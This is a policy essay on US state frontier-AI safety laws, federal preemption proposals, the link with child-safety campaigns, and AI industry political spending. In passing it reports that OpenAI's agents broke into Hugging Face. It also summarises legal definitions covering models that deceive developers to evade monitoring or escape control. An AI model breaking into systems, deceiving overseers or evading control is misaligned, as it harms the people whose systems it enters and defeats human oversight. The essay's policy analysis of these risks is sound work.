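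A frontier safety law fails both tests. SB 53 is meant to prevent disasters that would harm people of all ages, so it is not a child safety law. Most of its duties concern what a developer does before release or inside the company, such as assessing a model's dangers and guarding its weights, which the drafts call development. The usual exemption for general laws does not cover SB 53 either, because the law applies only to AI developers.

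| Proposal | Protection for child safety laws | State chatbot law | State frontier safety law |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium (May 2025) | None | Blocked | Blocked |
| Blackburn–Cruz version (June 2025) | Exempt unless unduly burdensome | Uncertain | Blocked |
| Statute planned in the executive order (December 2025) | Exempt | Kept | Exposed |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | Rules on released products exempt | Mostly kept | Replaced by federal rules |
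| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Exempt | Kept | Replaced by federal rules |

Lawyers mostly agree about which state laws the June draft would block. *US Federal*, by the law firm DLA Piper, expected laws on companion chatbots to survive but considered the three frontier safety laws at risk. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* agreed that a chatbot law focused on how companies offer the product would be easier to preserve, but warned that the distinction is less clear when a law requires changes to training, testing or design. Adam's Law is a borderline case because it requires a risk assessment before a company releases a new chatbot.

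A state could try to protect frontier safety rules by putting them in a children's bill. The *National Meat* decision suggests that judges would strike down the parts that regulate development, whatever the bill was called. The exception in the FRONTIER Act might cover more of these rules, since it protects laws concerning minors without mentioning development. But the state would still have to show that a rule about bioweapons or runaway agents was really about children.

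An exception for child safety laws also changes who has a reason to oppose a bill. If the bill leaves state chatbot laws alone, a parents' group can stay neutral without betraying the people it represents, and frontier safety advocates lose an ally with far more voters. There is some evidence that groups respond this way. When Pallone won protection for stricter state laws in the KIDS Act, 15 children's and medical groups endorsed a package that many advocates still considered weak. But the 2025 moratorium shows that a poorly drafted exception can fail to satisfy anyone, and some child safety campaigners distrust the companies too much to accept a promise.

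Frontier safety groups have an interest in keeping their cause tied to child safety. Brad Carson, ARI's president, opposed the June draft, arguing in part that state lawmakers had fought for families while Congress stalled. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised the draft's attention to loss of control but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". He pointed out that states had already done far more on child safety. That argument was accurate about the June draft but has less force against a bill that preserves every state law protecting minors.

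### The case for one national standard

The practical argument for preemption is that developers train a model once and sell it everywhere. They can change a chatbot's settings for users in California, but it would be impractical to train one model for Illinois and another for Texas. The strictest state would in effect set the rule for the whole country, and voters in the other 49 would have no say. Congressman Jay Obernolte's office presents the FRONTIER Act as a way to prevent a patchwork of state regulations. The Daily Signal's *If Congress Wants One National Standard for Online Child Safety* (2026) adds that many lawmakers worry such a patchwork could slow American companies in a race with China.

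NCOSE's *House Guts KOSA of Key Protections & Adds Preemption Clause* disputes the patchwork argument, pointing out that technology companies already deal with different state laws on privacy, gambling and age checks. This is a good answer for websites, which can adjust their features by location, but a weaker one for training a model.

Blocking state AI laws with an exception for child safety would leave the largest and most varied body of state law in place and remove a small group of laws that largely agree. Legislators in 27 states introduced hundreds of bills on children's online safety in the first half of 2026, according to The Daily Signal. Only three states had comparable frontier safety laws, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports signs of a consensus among states on published safety frameworks. If compliance costs were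 the main worry, one would expect the bills to target the child safety laws instead. The more plausible aims are to stop states from passing stricter frontier laws later and to avoid a fight with parents.

That aim may be reasonable. A badly written state law on training could do real damage across the country, and state legislatures have few people who can judge one. Competition with China is also a better argument against strict future rules than against present ones, since publishing a safety plan costs very little compared with training a frontier model.

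Bullock makes the best argument for federal rules, that only the federal government could regulate frontier AI competently if the risks became severe. It has the classified information and the technical agencies, but it needs years to build expertise, so Congress should start soon. State laws have limits. Illinois requires outside audits, but the developers choose and pay the auditors, and the state has no explicit power to write detailed rules for them. xAI could comply with California's law with a brief, general safety plan. A federal regulator can fail too, and Bullock notes that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

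But this is an argument for a federal law, which does not require preemption. Congress could create the auditors and the emergency power and still let the states go further. FOSI recommends a similar arrangement for children's online safety, with a federal baseline that states can build on within reason. Preemption is in the bill mainly because Obernolte and much of his party want it, and they may not vote for the bill without it. Whether frontier safety advocates should accept preemption depends on how likely they think Congress is to act without it, and how likely the states are to pass something much stronger.

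The November election has made the concession look smaller. Democrats will hold majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 19 November Trahan's office published a revised summary of the bill that calls for "floor preemption". According to Broadband Breakfast, this would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law does and override weaker ones. The three frontier safety laws would then survive wherever they are stricter than the federal law.

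Someone would still have to decide which law is more protective. Suppose a state requires incident reports within 72 hours but covers only companies with over $500 million in revenue, while the federal law allows 15 days and covers smaller companies too. The state law is stricter about deadlines, and the federal law is stricter about which companies must report. A court could compare the laws as a whole or provision by provision, and a company would prefer whichever method removed more of its duties.

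A floor would also give industry little of what it wanted, because it would leave in place the stricter state laws that industry hopes to stop. Trump can veto any bill until January 2029, and the Democrats' majorities are well short of the two-thirds needed to override him.

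## State laws on catastrophic AI risk and what child safety did for them

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, the three frontier safety laws that Congress has considered overriding, were signed between September 2025 and July 2026. In several other states, lawmakers combined similar rules with protections for children. The best-known of those bills, in Utah, failed after the White House objected. The backlash against social media gave the sponsors of these bills arguments and allies, but other causes better explain most of the results.

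### What the laws require

The three laws have nearly identical definitions, duties and enforcement, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, so the Illinois text is a good guide to all of them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most duties apply to "large" developers, which have over $500 million in annual revenue.

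The Act sets the threshold for a catastrophe where SB 53 does, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute to the harm in one of three ways:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
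- evading the control of its developer or user

A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it tests for and addresses these risks and how it protects unreleased model weights. It must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. It must also hire an outside auditor each year. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but the Act gives injured people no right to sue. The reporting and whistleblower rules take effect in January 2027 and the framework and audit requirements a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

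Under Illinois's narrow definition of an incident, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, or if the model deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the company would probably have to report a similar attack only under the deception clause, and its lawyers could dispute whether that clause applied.

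None of these duties concerns children.

### California and New York

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill on frontier models, in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. Between the two decisions, the Garcia and Raine families sued chatbot makers over the deaths of their sons. The families' cases may have changed the politics of AI safety in California, including on catastrophic risk, but the timing alone does not show that they did.

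Newsom's other decisions in autumn 2025 make that less likely. Within weeks of signing SB 53, he signed SB 243, the milder companion chatbot bill, and vetoed AB 1064, the stricter one. If the deaths had been his main influence, they should have had the most effect on the bill about such deaths. Both bills he signed require companies to write and publish a plan, which is much easier than meeting AB 1064's standard. This suggests that SB 53's wording mattered more than sympathy for the families.

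The comparison has limits because frontier models also became much more capable between 2024 and 2025, which could have persuaded Newsom even without the children's cases. The backlash might also have had an earlier effect, by making legislators more willing to take on technology companies. But SB 53 has no child protection plan, and the legislature dealt with child safety in separate bills.

New York's legislature also gave its governor a text closer to what she wanted, amending the RAISE Act in 2026 to match terms her office had set when it became law, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026). NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) notes that New York had initially passed an audit requirement similar to Illinois's, but Illinois is the first state to require audits every year. New York had a separate law on AI companions, in force since November 2025,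 so legislators didn't need the RAISE Act to protect children from chatbots.

### Illinois dropped the child protection plan

In February 2026 Illinois Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, filed a bill that covered both catastrophic AI risk and child safety. *SB3261* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026) would require frontier developers and large chatbot providers to publish a "public safety and child protection plan". Sue Rezin, a Republican, signed on as a co-sponsor within the month. The Senate sent the bill to its AI and Social Media committee, along with Edly-Allen's bill on AI companions and a separate AI Safety Measures Act (Illinois General Assembly, *Senate AI and Social Media*, 2026).

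The joint bill went no further in the Senate, and the House sent its own version back to the Rules Committee in March. In May the sponsors took SB 315, which had been in the Senate since January 2025 under the title "Business-Tech", and replaced its contents with rules on frontier models alone. Another senator, Laura Ellman, sponsored a separate bill on companion chatbots, SB 316.

The Senate then passed SB 315 by 52–5 on 21 May, and the House passed it by 110–0 six days later, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. The Illinois Senate Democrats report that SB 316 passed the Senate on the same day as SB 315, but the campaign group Public Citizen lists it as failed in its tracker, *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*. The frontier safety bill therefore did better without the child protection plan than the chatbot bill did on its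 own.

Edly-Allen did argue that lawmakers couldn't approach AI as they had approached social media, according to Schweikert's (2026) report on the House vote for Capitol News Illinois. But the evidence that supporters gave legislators was mostly about other dangers. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports committee testimony from Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safety laws. He said three leading companies had found in their own safety evaluations that their models could give meaningful help in building a biological weapon. Supporters also pointed to Mythos, the Anthropic model with unusual hacking abilities. At the signing, the House sponsor, Daniel Didech, compared AI to cars, electricity and air travel, which governments made safer without banning them, an argument that didn't rely on social media.

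Company support is a stronger explanation for the result. OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for SB 315, which is unusual for a bill that regulates them. OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the AI and Social Media committee in April that the federal government should lead on frontier safety, but that Illinois, California and New York could together create "a de facto national direction of travel". Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). If a company already has to comply in two states, a third state's law with the same rules adds little cost and makes a stricter, different law elsewhere a bit less likely.

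Amendments also won over sceptics. At a hearing on 13 May the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, said he saw nothing in the bill to stop his next-door neighbour from working as an auditor. Amendments requested by Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the Secure AI Project and the state's emergency management agency then specified who could do the audits, delayed them until 2028 and made clear that the bill created no new civil liability. On 27 May Curran became one of the bill's chief co-sponsors.

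Other companies still disliked the audits. TechNet, the industry lobby, objected that private auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Jeremy Kudon, who represents start-ups at the American Innovators Network, complained that Illinois had departed from the text that the industry wanted all three states to share.

It is hard to identify any effect of the social media backlash on these events. The House voted 110–0, so no single argument can have been decisive, and a bill backed by the two best-known companies it regulates would probably have passed without the backlash. The backlash was certainly strong in Illinois that spring. Days after SB 315 cleared the legislature, so did a bill on addictive feeds and overnight notifications, which EPIC's *Illinois passes Children's Social Media Safety Act* (2026) describes. The backlash may have made members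 of both parties comfortable voting for any bill that restrained technology companies, but there is no way to tell from the votes.

To pass this easily, the law had to be modest. Wisor pointed out that the auditors will check only whether a developer follows its own framework, so a developer could comply fully with a weak framework and still release a dangerous model.

### Utah joined the two causes

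Utah's HB 286 was the fullest attempt to combine child safety and catastrophic risk in one law. Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, is a Republican in a state that had already passed laws on social media. The bill, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), would have required large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a public safety plan much like the frameworks in California and Illinois. A large developer whose chatbot had at least a million monthly users and was likely to attract minors would also have needed a child protection plan.

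The bill would have required a developer to plan for child safety risks, defined as the risk that its chatbot would behave towards a minor in a way that, in a person, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, injury or severe emotional distress. This definition avoided listing forbidden topics, a practice that tends to bring social media laws into conflict with the First Amendment. The child protection plan would also have covered less powerful models, since it applied to any general-purpose model behind the company's chatbot.

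The bill's weakness was that both plans applied only to developers that had trained a model above the computing threshold and earned at least $500 million a year. Character.AI would almost certainly have been too small. Because the bill borrowed its thresholds from a frontier safety law, it protected children who used ChatGPT but left out many who used specialised companion chatbots.

On catastrophic risk, by contrast, the Utah bill was stricter in some ways than the bill Illinois passed. It would have required developers to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody was hurt, and any loss of control that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would have fit that definition much more easily. But the Utah bill allowed 15 days for most reports, while Illinois allowed 72 hours.

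The child safety half of the bill brought supporters whom a bill about bioweapons would hardly have attracted. Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public* says that Fiefia drew on AI experts and child safety groups, and includes endorsements from the Secure AI Project and from Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI. Encode's Adam Billen said social media had taught the lesson that "we can't trust tech companies to voluntarily choose to protect our families". The release also cites a survey in which 90% of Utah voters supported requiring developers to adopt protocols to "manage critical risks and protect children". The question combined the two aims, so it can't show how many voters would have supported managing critical risks alone.

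The bill cleared its committee 8–0 in late January, with two members absent (Utah House of Representatives, 2026).

White House officials had meanwhile been urging Fiefia to drop HB 286. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that they spoke with him several times over two weeks but offered no changes that would make the bill acceptable. On 12 February the White House sent the Republican leader of the state Senate a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which calls it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda" and gives no legal reason.

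Fiefia answered on the House floor with the story of a teenager named Adam, who he said had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life. Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) quotes his claim that the company had rushed the product out to beat a competitor and broken its own safety protocols. These details match the Raine family's allegations against OpenAI, which denies responsibility, and no court has ruled on them. The example was well chosen to support both of the bill's plans, because a company that cuts short its testing endangers a lonely teenager and might also miss a dangerous capability.

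The House majority leader still moved to set the bill aside, and it never got a final vote. Bereaved parents from the group ParentsRISE! wrote to the governor and legislative leaders that "we are watching the same deadly cycle begin again" (Cabrera, 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*). They called the bill the bare minimum.

The House speaker, Mike Schultz, explained the decision mainly by the bill's rules on catastrophic risk, saying he understood the administration's concerns about states telling the federal government what to do on national security. He said the House would keep studying HB 286 and would "for sure" advance Fiefia's narrower bill on companion chatbots. His remarks suggest that the rules on catastrophic risk helped defeat the child protection plan, which supporters had hoped would help those rules pass. The White House didn't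 specify in its one sentence which half of the bill it objected to. But Mintz's *White House AI Policy Update* (2026) points out that Trump had hinted in his December order that child safety laws would be exempt from preemption, and HB 286 got no exemption despite its child protection plan.

The narrower chatbot bill then failed too. It passed the House 68–1 but lost in the Senate 12–15 on 5 March, according to the Better Utah Institute. PBS Utah (2026) attributes both failures to concerns over some of the bills' provisions and to the White House's opposition to HB 286. Since a bill purely about children also lost, separating child safety from catastrophic risk would not have been enough to save either.

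Campaigners described the bill in whichever way suited them. The AI safety lobby group Americans for Responsible Innovation titled its press release *White House Pressures Utah to Drop Kids AI Safety Bill* (MacKenzie), leaving out catastrophic risk. In it, the group's president, Brad Carson, accused David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, of being ready to "steamroll any law that gets in tech's way".

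### Tennessee, Nebraska and Connecticut

In 2026, legislators in Utah, Illinois, Nebraska and Tennessee proposed bills that combined catastrophic AI risk with child safety, according to Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety*. None of the four bills had produced a frontier safety law by July, when Illinois became the third state to have one. The Illinois law covers only catastrophic risk.

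The White House treated Tennessee's bill differently. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project told the state's AI advisory council in April that federal officials had reviewed the bill and that the drafters had incorporated their feedback, StateScoop reports. Doris argued that the bill fell within the administration's exceptions because it focused on child safety and transparency and did not tell developers how to build models. That description also fit Utah's bill, whose sponsor had likewise said it wouldn't touch development. The administration may have learned from the criticism over Utah, or Tennessee may have been willing to change more. Either way, the child safety provisions got the sponsors a negotiation with the White House, which could then shape the bill's frontier rules too.

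Connecticut is the best evidence that a combined bill can pass. Its legislature approved SB 5, which bans AI companions for minors and requires frontier developers to let employees report risks anonymously and to keep company leaders informed about how they handle those reports. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the bill was a compromise after three years of debate and an earlier veto threat. It also covers AI in hiring and other employment decisions, so the companion ban alone does not explain why it passed. Its rules for frontier models are much lighter than those in California, New York and Illinois. They require whistleblowing channels but not the full set of duties to publish frameworks and report incidents. Child safety measures may help pass a modest provision on frontier models more easily than a demanding one.

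### Counting the bills

If child safety were crowding out action on catastrophic risk, one would expect many bills on child safety and few on catastrophic risk. A rough count for 2025 and 2026 fits that pattern, at least for bills introduced.

| | Chatbots and children | Frontier safety |
|---|---|---|
| Bills introduced | Nearly 100 on chatbots by August 2026 | At least 11 |
| Laws by the end of 2025 | At least 2 (California, New York) | 2 (California, New York) |
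| Passed in 2026 | At least 4 (California, Connecticut and states in the Pacific Northwest) | 1 full law (Illinois), plus New York's amendments and Connecticut's whistleblower rules |

The chatbot total comes from Ambrose and excludes the hundreds of broader bills on children's online safety. The frontier total consists of SB 53, the RAISE Act and its amendment, three Illinois bills, and one bill each in Connecticut, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. It includes only bills highlighted in law firm publications, the trade press and legislative records, so a complete tracker would find more. In August, the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed only four enacted measures under restrictions on AI developers and deployers: the Illinois law, the RAISE Act, its amendment and a Virginia measure on independent verification organisations.

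Legislators introduced perhaps nine times as many chatbot bills as frontier safety bills but had passed only about twice as many laws. Frontier safety bills therefore seem to have had a better chance of becoming law, which is mild evidence against crowding out. The evidence is only mild because an incomplete list of frontier bills will tend to include the ones that passed and miss those that failed with little notice.

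A larger count on one side would not prove displacement anyway. There are several ordinary reasons to expect more bills about children:

- Every state has parents who complain to their legislators, but only a few companies build frontier models. A fourth identical frontier law would change very little, since the developers already have to comply with three.
- Many of the children's bills would exist if nobody had ever proposed a frontier safety law. They continue a campaign about social media that began years earlier.
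- Joint bills like Utah's belong in both columns, so the categories do not compete as neatly as a table implies.

The number of bills is also a poor guide to their content. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) notes that most of the hundreds of AI laws that states have enacted are study committees, school guidelines and other measures that place no duties on developers. A single law like SB 315 matters more to catastrophic risk than dozens of these measures.

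### What would show crowding out

To test properly whether the issue of children and chatbots crowds out frontier safety, a researcher would need two groups of similar states, one of which took up that issue for a reason unrelated to frontier models, such as a local family's lawsuit. The researcher would then compare how much attention frontier safety bills received in each group before and after that point.

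Suppose ten states had a prominent local chatbot case and ten did not, and two states in each group held a hearing on a frontier safety bill in 2025. In 2026, three states with a case and five states without one held such a hearing. Hearings increased in both groups, so a simple count would show no displacement. But the increase was two hearings smaller in the states with a case, and that difference would be an estimate of what the chatbot cases crowded out. This difference-in-differences comparison relies on the assumption that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the lawsuits.

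With only three full frontier safety laws in the country, such a study could not detect an effect on laws passed unless it were very large. Hearings, committee votes and sponsors' choices would give more data. Researchers could check which bill legislators kept as a deadline approached when they had filed both kinds. States that cap the number of bills each member may introduce would be a good place to look, because a chatbot bill there takes a place that another bill could have had.

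Illinois and Utah already offer two small examples of legislators making this choice, with opposite results. In Illinois, Edly-Allen filed a joint bill, a companion bill and a frontier bill, and the text on frontier models became law. In Utah, the House speaker shelved the bill that included catastrophic risk and backed the one on companions. His choice looks like crowding out, but he made it after the White House attacked the bill he shelved, and he gave no sign that the House lacked time for both.

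Federal pressure is a serious rival explanation for the national pattern too. Tech Policy Press (2026), reviewing the first half of the year, found that states' new AI laws had shifted towards child safety, data centres and consumer protection, and considered it likely that the preemption campaign had helped to cause this. Trump's order had signalled leniency towards child safety laws, which gave cautious legislators who wanted to act on AI a reason to choose children. According to MultiState, the order's threat to broadband money influenced Virginia's lawmakers to hold back on AI bills. In a table of bills, the result would look like crowding out, but the cause would be the federal exception for child safety rather than parents' campaigns for chatbot laws. Tech Policy Press also found no simple pattern in which states had been affected most, by party or by their share of the broadband money,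 so this explanation needs a better test as well.

California, New York and Connecticut all passed rules on both chatbots and frontier models. The two causes may have helped each other, or these legislatures may just be more eager to regulate technology companies.

Crowding out could still happen later, once state lawmakers feel they have dealt with AI. While SB 315 was before the Senate, Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, warned that modest standards might "get locked in as the long-term norm". After the signing, Wisor wanted the next step to be having outsiders judge whether a model is safe to release. But Didech, the sponsor whose support he would need in the House, said further work would probably cover medical care and education.

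## AI safety groups and the child-safety cause: the argument and the 2026 campaign

The campaigners behind the frontier safety bills in Illinois and Utah worked alongside a much larger movement to protect children online. People mainly concerned with catastrophic risk disagree about whether to join that movement, use its momentum for other goals or stay away from it. The question became more urgent in 2026 because AI companies, executives and investors funded election campaigns on both sides of the regulation debate, and both sides said they wanted to protect children.

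### The case for joining

Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media told Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, that concern for children had "caused safety to become a conversation in AI" when politicians had mostly been asking how to beat China.

The child-safety cause can also produce rules for the companies that build frontier models. Weiss compares a chatbot to a car seat, which manufacturers must test before selling. The first version of AB 1064, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2025, would have required safety audits of AI products. Weiss thinks that a developer forced to ask what harm its product does would find dangers that have nothing to do with children. Sonia Livingstone, a psychologist at the London School of Economics, argues in the same article that rules on product design handle unforeseen risks better than rules against particular harms do, and that a rule against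 flattery would protect adults as well.

The best reply is that testers find only the dangers they look for. Legislators removed the audit from AB 1064 before the bill reached Newsom. Adam's Law brought an audit back in 2026, but it covers only harm to children, so its auditors have no reason to look for other dangers.

Some people in the AI safety movement point out that child safety campaigners, unlike most of AI's critics, have won limits on AI models. Developers often filter images more strictly than text, and pressure over sexual images of children is a likely reason. This shows that companies will restrict a product when the scandal would be bad enough. It is weaker evidence that they can restrict dangerous knowledge, because a step towards a weapon can look like ordinary chemistry and is harder to recognise than a nude image.

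Another argument for campaigning on child safety is that it could reach a larger audience. Message tests have found extinction warnings the least effective at getting the public to act. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a 2025 survey by the research group Seismic in which existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that tries to explain extinction risk to ordinary people, says the movement has to "take side roads to get to the destination". Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, attributes worries about children, jobs and data centres to one underlying problem, that a few unaccountable billionaires control the technology.

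McCoy's diagnosis is politically effective, but it covers only part of the problem. A company with a good board and a strict regulator could still lose control of a model, because nobody yet knows how to make a very capable system reliably do what its developers intend. Voters who join the cause because of concerns about billionaires may be satisfied once those billionaires are held accountable, even if the control problem remains unsolved.

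### Leicht's case against narrow fixes

Soon after the Raine family sued OpenAI, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, set out the main case against a narrow response in *AI & Child Safety*. He accepts that the deaths of teenagers create a rare chance to legislate, but fears that politicians will waste it on age checks and special modes for children.

He first argues that these measures do not work, because children get around them or move to worse services. The Australian results mostly support his argument, but his claim that age limits have failed on every platform required to use them is too strong, since some checks do stop casual use by younger children.

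His second, less familiar argument is that a weak child safety law can protect companies more than children. Suppose a 13-year-old uses her brother's account and a chatbot encourages her to harm herself. Before the law, her parents would ask why the company had built such a product. Afterwards, the company can say that it checked ages as required and that the girl, her brother or her parents broke the rules. Adam's Law leaves some room for this defence because it holds a company at fault only if it failed to take reasonable measures. The parents' lawyers would answer that every company knows children borrow accounts, so a careful one would have planned for it.

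Leicht therefore expected AI developers to support narrow rules in the hope that the pressure would then go away. The first half of that prediction has held up well, since OpenAI began estimating users' ages in January 2026 and supported Adam's Law in the summer. But the pressure continued. By November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users, and Congress had more children's bills before it than a year earlier. The chance to legislate has lasted longer than Leicht feared, which weakens the argument that a narrow law wastes it.

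Leicht wants a debate about how persuasive AI systems should treat users of any age, rather than age gates. He leans towards "regulatory markets", in which legislators would set goals, a government agency would license private regulators, and those regulators would work out how developers should meet the goals. He likes this partly because rules written for today's chatbots may be outdated in a few years. The two-hour daily limit in Adam's Law, for example, could make little sense if people stop using AI through an app that they open and close.

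Leicht admits that he doesn't know what the final policy should be, and legislators who face grieving families and already have a finished bill are unlikely to wait for one. The regulatory market also has the same problem as the Illinois audits, because a developer that can choose its regulator may choose a lenient one. And Leicht thinks private governance is more promising for near-term harms than for long-term risks, so legislators who took his advice on child safety would still have to write a separate frontier safety law.

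Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, told Transformer that he worried about a patchwork of laws that each target one risk. Ideally, he said, federal law would require transparency and auditing from frontier companies and address child safety within that framework. Utah's HB 286 was a state version of this idea, but its thresholds, borrowed from frontier safety law, would probably have excluded Character.AI. A single framework is simpler, but child safety groups would have to accept a law designed around a different problem.

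### Would a broad movement drift?

Leicht also objects to building a popular movement at all. He says it would turn AI safety into an "omnicause", taking on so many complaints that the original one drops out of whatever law finally passes. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, says an alliance with general opponents of AI would fill up with passionate people who misunderstand the situation. He gives the example of data centres' water use, where the two groups can't agree on the facts.

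Some researchers who expect AI to soon surpass humans go further. They think drastic measures would help, such as an international agreement to stop building more capable models, but that no government will adopt them unless its officials understand why they are needed. A senator does not learn from a hearing about flirtatious chatbots that developers may be unable to control their own systems. The senator may even conclude that AI is about as dangerous as Instagram.

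This objection is serious for anyone who wants a global halt, but weak for supporters of laws like SB 53, because legislators can require a company to publish its safety plan without believing that the company might cause human extinction. The Illinois House approved audits unanimously, though presumably not every member was worried about extinction.

McCoy replies to Leicht that Congress will legislate on AI whether or not the experts approve, and that the organised groups that take part will shape the result. He calls the reluctance to campaign a kind of "anti-politics". Cathy Rogers, a researcher at Social Change Lab, is less sure that such groups can work together. The climate movement's many quarrelling groups share the goal of slowing and reversing warming, but striking screenwriters, neighbours of a data centre and researchers worried about superintelligence have no comparable shared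 goal.

PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more capable AI, has a practical way around this. Felix de Simone, its organising director, says it welcomes people with any worry about AI if they agree with the group's proposed solution. Applied to child safety, this approach would mean that AI safety and child-safety groups work together only on shared demands. The clearest shared demand in 2025 was that Congress should not override state AI laws. Later preemption bills left state child safety laws in place, which made it easier to divide the groups on that issue. Stronger whistleblower protection would be a more durable shared demand, as would audits before release if they covered dangers to adults.

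Another worry is that someone who warns that AI might kill everyone, and then campaigns on several other causes, can lose credibility by looking like an activist with a broader agenda. Listeners who dislike the other causes may reject the warning too. People who make this argument usually cite climate change, which became a partisan issue in the United States although it threatened members of both parties. De Simone, a former climate campaigner, says AI activists must avoid that outcome "at all costs".

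This objection seems weak when applied to child safety. Senators from both parties voted for KOSA, and voters in both parties support most chatbot safeguards. The dispute is also about AI products, so an AI safety group can explain its interest fairly easily. Most other causes would hurt such a group more, and taking positions on immigration or foreign wars would hurt it far more.

Leicht also worries that street protest ties respectable organisations to extremists. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted in PauseAI's public chat. PauseAI condemned the attack. The suspect had written about extinction, not about children, so a movement that focused only on catastrophic risk would have had the same problem. *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that organised politics gives angry people something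 better to do, but both it and Leicht offer only anecdotes as evidence.

### Could the allies' laws do harm?

Other critics object to child safety activism itself. They think most of it makes life worse by restricting what people can read and making them identify themselves, and that AI safety groups should not help. The evidence about age checks gives this view some support. So does the makeup of the coalition against KOSA, which includes civil liberties groups that might otherwise back whistleblower rights or limits on government use of AI.

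Supporters can reply that a group need not endorse everything its allies want. It could back limits on memory and manipulation in companion chatbots and stay out of the fight over age verification. Staying out would be hard, because the provision critics dislike most is the one a leading child safety group considers indispensable. Weiss told Transformer that age assurance was "the linchpin to most regulatory issues when it comes to kids". A group that sat out that fight couldn't expect much help from its allies in the next one.

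Child safety groups have said little in public about AI safety groups using their cause. Weiss's remarks suggest he sees the overlap as an advantage. Campaigners who complain that children are being used blame Congress and the technology companies. In 2025, for example, researchers at the Institute for Family Studies accused lawmakers of holding children's bills hostage to preemption. In Utah, bereaved parents defended a bill that was half about catastrophic risk.

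They would have grounds for complaint, though. Utah's House speaker said that bill was shelved mainly because of its rules on catastrophic risk, and its protections for children were shelved too.

### Two networks and what they wanted

The allies of AI safety groups in the 2026 campaign included an AI company. The industry's money went mostly through two networks, each with one arm for Democratic races and one for Republican races, so the same donors could fund praise of Trump in one district and attacks on him in another.

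| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna; the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | Anthropic |
| Reported funding | $125 million | $40 million from Anthropic |
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
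| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values |

The funding figures come from *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), a Bellingcat investigation. Leading the Future is a super PAC and has to name its donors. Public First Action, the non-profit at the centre of the other network, does not have to, although Anthropic announced its own gifts. This lack of disclosure is awkward for a group that wants AI companies to disclose more. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, is also the president of the lobby group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

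AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to such groups by late September, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The Center, which campaigns for limits on money in politics, says this strategy copies that of the cryptocurrency industry, which spent heavily in 2024 to elect friendly lawmakers and intimidate others. According to Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026), the industry-backed PACs aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them.

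The donors' interests are clear. Andreessen Horowitz owns stakes in many AI companies, which would be cheaper to run under one light set of rules. OpenAI sells its products in every state and would prefer not to deal with fifty state legislatures. Brockman gave as an individual, but his fortune depends largely on OpenAI.

Anthropic has commercial interests too. It already publishes safety plans and tests its models for dangerous capabilities, so a law that requires both costs it little and may cost a careless rival more. It also markets itself to businesses as the careful developer, and it filed to sell shares to the public in October. Its support for regulation may also be sincere, since its founders left OpenAI in a dispute over safety and it supported state rules before it had a political network. Voters can judge a bill without settling the company's motives, but a child safety group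 that takes help from Public First should know whose money it is.

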